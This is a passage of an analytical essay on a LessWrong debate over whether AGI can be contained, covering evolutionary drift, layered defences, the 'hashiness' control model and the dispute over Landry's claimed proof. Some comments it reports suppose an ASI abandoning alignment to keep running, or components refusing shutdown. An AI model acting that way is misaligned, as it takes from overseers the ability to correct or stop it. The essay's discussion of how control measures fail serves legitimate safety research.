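A LessWrong user called chasmani proposed stopping the process by preventing copying errors, since natural selection needs variation. Error-correcting codes can make these errors as rare as anyone likes. For example, if each stored copy of a bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority vote among three copies is wrong about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100 million.

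Ellen replied that error correction works for a signal in a single channel but not for everything that can vary in AGI. Redundant copies can fix a flipped bit and checksums can catch a damaged data packet, but neither can detect that a perfectly transmitted program is malicious. Errors become harder to define at each higher level of a system. Learning also involves intended changes to the code, and copying a harmful change accurately does not make it safe.

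Ellen added that monitoring any piece of code takes more code, which has side effects of its own. That is not true of every check, since a 4-byte checksum can detect errors in a 1,500-byte packet on an ordinary computer network. But the checksum can be this short because the error is easy to define, unlike harm to humans.

Chasmani accepted much of this and suggested a narrower use of error correction. A supervising AI could keep only its goal of preventing runaway selection fixed and police everything else. Chasmani acknowledged that the supervisor would have to win every time, because a self-replicating variant would have to win only once. Another participant pointed out that when a person's immune system fails to stop a cancer, only that person dies, but a single AI in charge of the world would have no such margin for error. Chasmani concluded that the outcome depends on whether an AI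 can predict or control its own future innovations indefinitely, which is the same issue as in step 5.

### Does the argument assume incompetence or endless time?

One reader assumed that the claimed proofs relied on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. The reader thought the drift could matter sooner only if the superintelligence were incompetent and put too little effort into monitoring itself. Petillo answered that the argument does not rely on infinite time, and that the superintelligence would be incompetent only in the sense of failing at an impossible task, which more effort would not change. This is a fair account of the argument, but it depends on step 5 to show that the task is impossible.

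A commenter named Dakara suggested that a competent ASI could build 100 layers of defence, each watched by the others, and replace any layer that malfunctioned. Evolution would have to defeat all 100 at once. If each layer had a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the probability of all 100 failing together would be 10^−100. But if a single shared flaw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling every layer each year, extra layers would not reduce that risk, and the chance that the defences would last 1,000 years would be about 37 per cent. The ASI itself could be such a flaw, because it repairs all the layers and its values might change.

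Dakara also proposed that the ASI could consist of 100 parts that must all agree before it acts, with only one part learning anything new at a time. If the new knowledge corrupted that part, the other 99 would notice its strange plans and replace it. This would protect the ASI's values from sudden changes but work less well against gradual ones, since the other parts would sometimes have to approve plans based on knowledge they lacked.

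Landry objected that a more powerful ASI needs a more powerful control system, which adds its own complexity and dangers. He compared the ASI to a nuclear bomb trying to contain its own explosion. The comparison assumes that ASI is more like a bomb, which cannot regulate its energy, than a nuclear reactor, which can. Petillo conceded more than Landry did, agreeing that the relative strength of evolution and the ASI's defences was a crux that people could investigate rigorously.

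### Would an aligned ASI shut itself down?

Another commenter compared an aligned ASI to a villager who loves his neighbours and learns, after a werewolf bites him, that he will kill them all at the next full moon. The villager would kill himself before then to protect them. Likewise, if people can work out that an ASI will not stay aligned, so can the ASI, and if it cares about people it will shut itself down.

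Landry called this argument circular because it assumed that an ASI could protect people in the first place. But the commenter had assumed only that the ASI starts out aligned, as Petillo's post does, and shutting down takes far less control than protecting people forever. Landry's more relevant reply was that an ASI might have further goals, and might abandon alignment and keep itself running if it discovered that alignment could not last.

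Petillo thought the outcome would depend on when the ASI recognised the danger. In a laboratory, it might only have to persuade its operators that building ASI was a bad idea. Once it had spread across the world, shutting down could make matters worse, because the components that survived would be those hardest to switch off. The objection therefore exempts an ASI that recognises the danger early and cares enough to act from Petillo's conclusion that an ASI would destroy all life whatever its original values.

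Dakara suggested a less drastic course, in which the ASI would help humanity for 20 years and then destroy itself. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity would have about an 82 per cent chance of surviving the 20 years. Landry doubted that every component would comply with the shutdown, and noted that if there were several ASIs, one of them might refuse. Petillo raised a similar problem for an ASI that limited itself by continuing to depend on people for maintenance. Someone else could build an ASI without that limit, and to prevent this the first ASI might need the power it had given up.

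## Has the argument been turned into a proof that others can check?

Landry has called his argument a proof. In one essay he compared its technique to Galois theory, which explains why no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves fifth-degree equations. He said it also had aspects of Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided.

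Ellen says he has never claimed that there is a mathematical proof, only that Landry reasoned in a different kind of formal notation. He mentions Gödel and Galois only to give mathematicians a rough idea of the reasoning. After critics objected to the word "proof", he and Landry switched to "formal reasoning". Ellen points out that engineers who verify software write proofs in notations other than ordinary mathematics. That is true, but those notations have fixed rules, so a stranger or a computer can check each step without asking the author what a term means. Landry's notation did not allow this, so Ellen proposed in *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* to write the first version in mathematical notation.

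The proposal compares the difficulty with the reception of earlier impossibility results, including the CAP theorem about databases spread over several computers. Suppose a broken cable separates two computers that hold copies of the same record. If a customer changes the record on one and someone then asks the other for it, the second computer must either give the outdated version or refuse to answer. So no design can both keep the copies consistent and always answer when the network splits. Computer scientists argued for years about what this meant in practice, but anyone can follow the reasoning. Gödel's methods were unfamiliar in 1931, but he published them in full. Physicists spent decades testing Bell's theorem to learn how nature behaves, but they already had his derivation. These cases show that a correct theorem can meet resistance, but they do less to explain why Landry's critics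 still have no theorem to check.

### The hashiness model

Landry arrived at a simpler version of the uncontainability argument over five conversations with Anders Sandberg, which began at a conference panel. The second covered how control of AGI would work, and the fourth covered how the control system, the AGI and the human environment feed into one another. The fifth produced the hashiness model. Ellen wrote that Sandberg needed eight hours of conversation to understand it clearly.

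The model represents the AGI and its controller as Boolean functions, which turn one string of zeros and ones into another. Sandberg proposed ranking these functions by circuit complexity, the smallest number of simple logic gates that can compute a function, and by hashiness, how much a function mixes information. Hashiness is named after cryptographic hash functions, in which changing one input bit changes about half the output bits in a pattern that nobody can predict without running the function. Sandberg wanted to know when a controller could find a yes-or-no test that would let it keep the function representing the AGI producing a desired output.

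In an invented example of why mixing matters, a controller sets a machine's input bits to try to produce a particular result in 30 output bits.

| How the machine works | What the controller wants | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each output bit copies one known input bit | 30 chosen bits | 30 steps |
| Each output bit records whether a known group of input bits contains an odd number of ones | 30 chosen bits | About 27,000 steps |
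| The output mixes the input like a hash | 30 chosen bits | About 1 billion trials |
| The output mixes the input like a hash | Any result in the safe half of all outputs | 2 trials |

With a hash, the controller can do no better than try inputs until one works. If a fraction p of outputs is acceptable, this takes 1/p trials on average. Only one output in 2^30 matches all 30 chosen bits, so matching them takes about a billion trials on average. If half of all outputs are safe, finding a safe one takes two trials on average, even though the machine is just as unpredictable.

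The second row shows a difficulty in defining hashiness. Changing one input bit in that machine can also change about half the outputs, so it appears to mix thoroughly. But a controller that knows the groups can write 30 equations with 30 unknowns and solve them by ordinary algebra if a solution exists. "How much they mix information" is therefore too loose a measure for a theorem, which needs a definition that captures how hard the mixing is to undo.

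Whether the model supports Landry depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Ellen stresses the very many ways to incapacitate a complex organism, which suggests that safe outcomes are rare. A critic replied that people and automated systems correct failures in semiconductor factories before the failures kill everyone inside. Ellen answered that such factories also depend on a human economy, a constraint that self-sufficient machinery would not have. This is a good reason not to assume that AGI would be as safe as a factory, but it doesn't give a value for p.

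The model also needs an estimate of how hash-like real machinery is. Today's neural networks are far from hashes in at least one respect. Developers train them through many small adjustments that each improve the output slightly, which would not work on a hash because a small adjustment would scramble the result. The physical effects of machinery over many years may be much harder to steer. Ellen says the model is supposed to work under conservative assumptions, with an AGI that falls well short of cryptographic mixing and some allowance for how easily a controller can aim at conditions that are safe for people. A theorem proved under those assumptions would be much more persuasive than one about perfect hashes.

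How often the controller can intervene also matters. Suppose the machine acts 30 times, and half of its possible actions are safe each time. A controller that can test actions before each step needs about two trials per step, or 60 in total. A controller that can only choose one setting at the start must find one that makes all 30 actions safe, which takes about a billion trials if the machine mixes its inputs like a hash function. We could infer little about the first controller from a theorem about the second. Ellen could reply that some harms appear too late for step-by-step testing, and the proposal includes a promise to clarify how the proof applies to feedback repeated over time.

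Ellen has also described the model as a way to demonstrate that evolution can select among more effects than any control system can detect and correct. He argues that this gap widens as the system grows, because a more intelligent system needs more components, and the ways those components can interact with one another and their surroundings grow faster than their number. The arithmetic is right if every component can interact with every other: 100 components form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500. But engineers often restrict connections. If each component connects to only ten others, 1,000 components have 5,000 connections, and the number grows no faster than the system. Heat and chemicals are harder to restrict because they spread regardless of how the parts are wired. Even then, a control system can ignore harmless effects, so the proof also has to show that some of the effects it misses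 are lethal.

### From a promised paper to an exploratory study

The proposal set an ambitious schedule for the January to April 2025 camp. Team members would first write out the reasoning in prose, so that Ellen could check their understanding and they could find missing steps. They would spend a day at a whiteboard with Sandberg in Oxford or Stockholm, then write the mathematics and review one another's work. By April they would draft at least one paper for a journal and for the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment. The paper would define the terms, present the model mathematically, and give any proof by contradiction step by step. A mathematician from outside AI safety was also due to start independent work on a paper in December 2024.

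The team would leave substrate-needs convergence for later, so even a finished proof would have covered only half of the argument.

The project was well funded by the camp's standards. On the fundraising page for its eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp reported two grants totalling $305,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for the formalisation work. On the same page, the organisers estimated that they could run an edition with 25 projects on $40,000 in donations and about $21,000 in leftover money.

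The proposal set out to prove uncontainability, but AI Safety Camp's list of outputs from its tenth edition describes the project as "a first, exploratory step" toward finding which parameters matter for controlling an agent, and how fast the resources needed for control grow with them. In that summary, the team is still asking whether this growth is linear, exponential or marked by abrupt transitions, and whether there is any theoretical basis for agent control.

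That is a better starting point, because the answer could count against Landry's argument. If the resources needed to control a system rise in proportion to its complexity, a system twice as complex needs twice the resources, and it might be able to supply them. If they rise exponentially, each small increase in complexity could double the resources needed, and the system would soon be unable to supply enough. Petillo's formula, in which the need for control outgrows the power to control, assumed an answer to this question.

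If the transition were instead abrupt, only machinery below some level of complexity would be controllable. Some random logic puzzles have a transition like this. In one well-studied type, each rule constrains three yes-or-no variables. Large puzzles of this type almost always have a solution when there are fewer than about 4.27 rules per variable, and almost never have one when there are more. A similar threshold for controlling an agent would support a limit on what people build, but it would contradict the claim that every AGI is uncontainable unless all self-sufficient machinery lay above the threshold.

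### The charge of crankery

Much of the debate about Landry's work has been about whether anyone should spend time on it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI systems on human feedback, commented on the post in which Ellen described coming to agree with Landry. Christiano had read the essay that mentions Galois theory and concluded that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". He said that he had only read it lightly, that the judgement might reflect a blind spot among scientists, and that the next step was probably a clearer explanation.

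Christiano objected that Landry claimed complete certainty that AI safety was impossible without giving a clear argument, and relied on a term, "IM triple", that the essay did not define. He said the references to famous theorems worked at best as an allegory, with no mathematics behind them. He also noted that nobody can analyse all the long-term effects of having a child, yet people think there are acceptable ways to have one. He could not find the step in the essay that distinguished AGI from a child.

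Ellen answered by pointing to substrate-needs convergence, which does not apply to children. The limits on prediction were therefore not enough on their own.

Landry replied to the complaint about certainty by arguing that people can know for certain that something is impossible. The example was perpetual motion machines, which conservation of energy rules out. Christiano was willing to call such certainty about perpetual motion a forgivable exaggeration. Physicists have tested conservation of energy in many experiments and can state it as an equation, but nobody has an equivalent law for the control of AGI.

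In the same reply, Landry wrote that every step allowed in a proof has an allowed inverse, so that anyone who can derive Z from X can also derive X from Z. This is false. Every number divisible by four is even, but six is even and not divisible by four. The mistake justifies Christiano's wish to see the steps written out before trusting a claim of proof, but it does not refute the uncontainability argument, which may not depend on it.

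Landry also said he deliberately chose the phrase about being 100 per cent certain, expecting it to provoke some readers and so reveal who cared more about social signalling than about reasoning. This was a poor test, because a careful reader has good reason to distrust a claim of total certainty made without a derivation.

Ellen accused Christiano of a double standard. Christiano had once written that it felt as though avoiding the worst kinds of misalignment should be possible, and nobody had demanded a proof of that. Ellen argued that people who want to build a dangerous technology should have to show that it is safe. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to build, and it does not require anyone to prove that safety is impossible. But if neither side has a proof, the impossibility claim remains unproven. Landry's claim of certainty also needs much stronger support than Christiano's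 hunch.

A second critic on LessWrong, who read more of Landry's work, scanned a 134-page version of *An Immanent Metaphysics*, Landry's 517-page book of philosophy. The critic could not make sense of it and found several concrete statements that sounded wrong. The critic also read about 50 pages of articles on Landry's website and found them reasonably coherent but oddly worded, overconfident and loose with terms such as entropy. Ellen answered that Jim Rutt, a former chair of the Santa Fe Institute who is usually sceptical of metaphysics, had read the book and thought well enough of it to interview Landry. Ellen also asked why Sandberg would work with a crank.

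Sandberg's involvement is good evidence that the question can be studied seriously, but weaker evidence that Landry's answer is right. In the proposal, Sandberg calls uncontrollability a "thesis" and says a general toy model is needed to analyse it better. Ellen himself says only that Sandberg examined the part of the argument about insufficient control.

The same critic expected a paper by Landry and Sandberg to be correct rather than crankery, but only slightly relevant to AI because its premises would be too strong. The critic predicted that it would prove something like Rice's theorem or the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result that the simplest optimal controller of a system must act as a model of it. Ellen replied that both theorems show at least some limits to control.

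The prediction is plausible, because theorems about typical functions are much easier to prove than theorems about machines that people design. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all Boolean functions with n inputs need on the order of 2^n/n logic gates, or about 36 million for 30 inputs. But engineers routinely use functions with far more inputs and far fewer gates, because they choose functions that are easy to build. They could also choose machinery that is easy to control. To prove the critic wrong, the team would have to show that self-sufficient machinery cannot avoid the kind of mixing that defeats a controller.

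### How much patience should readers have?

Under the proposal, people would wait to look for flaws until they understand the model, because early critics tend to attack a position that Landry does not hold. Ellen admits that this means trusting, without good evidence in advance, that the effort will be worthwhile. That is fair to ask of someone joining a research team but less reasonable to ask of every sceptic, since raising an objection is often the quickest way to learn what an unclear term means.

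Another LessWrong user had asked for a short, concrete and fully specified argument built on a simple setup. Ellen said these aims conflicted, because a simple model would leave things out and a complete one would overwhelm readers. The user came to agree that the request was unrealistic but thought even an incomplete toy model would be a big step forward. But a toy model can be both simple and fully specified, as the 30-bit machine is. The hard part is showing that real machinery resembles it, and readers could judge that more easily if they had the model.

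When a sceptic put the chance that Landry's work was crankery above 90 per cent, Ellen asked about the remaining few per cent, given how much would change if alignment turned out to be impossible. This is a good reason to pay a few qualified people to investigate, as the grants did, but not for everyone else to spend months on the material, because proponents of many other unorthodox theories could say the same. Ellen has conceded that asking alignment researchers to verify the argument in Landry's own framework would have been a big red flag, and that it was sensible to translate it instead.

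### Effects on the camp

The dispute also affected the camp's fundraising for its eleventh edition. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Ellen seemed to have "gone off the deep end" and that this was the main reason he was not supporting the camp. He had heard three or four conversations in which people expressed substantial hesitations about the camp because of Ellen, and he would advise people against taking part for the same reason. When Ellen asked for specifics, Habryka said that Ellen made incomprehensible arguments and stated wrong things with great confidence, and that people had already spent many hours explaining the flaws. Ellen replied that it would be interesting to see Habryka's response once a core part of the argument was in mathematics.

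Linsefors said she would be surprised if Ellen's reputation was keeping many people away. She said that Ellen had not accepted any project she herself would have rejected, and that the organisers had little involvement in projects after accepting them. She also credited Ellen with keeping the camp running as other organisers came and went, and with doing most of the fundraising.

The application figures support Linsefors on overall numbers. AI Safety Camp reported 405 applications for its tenth edition, 65 per cent more than for the previous one, while the number of projects rose by only 19 per cent. Habryka could still be right about the people he knows, since total applications can rise while some experienced researchers stay away.

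Lucius Bushnaq, who had taken part in the sixth edition, supported the camp's fundraiser because of its track record but found Landry's arguments unconvincing. He had debated with Ellen and Landry in a shared document, where he argued that an ASI would be powerful enough to control any effects that evolution could select for. He felt unable to get his view across, and eventually stopped because the exchange had become draining. He thought Ellen had engaged energetically and in good faith, but was wrong in a way that fitted what people mean by "crank". Ellen objected that Bushnaq had stated a conviction without arguing for it.
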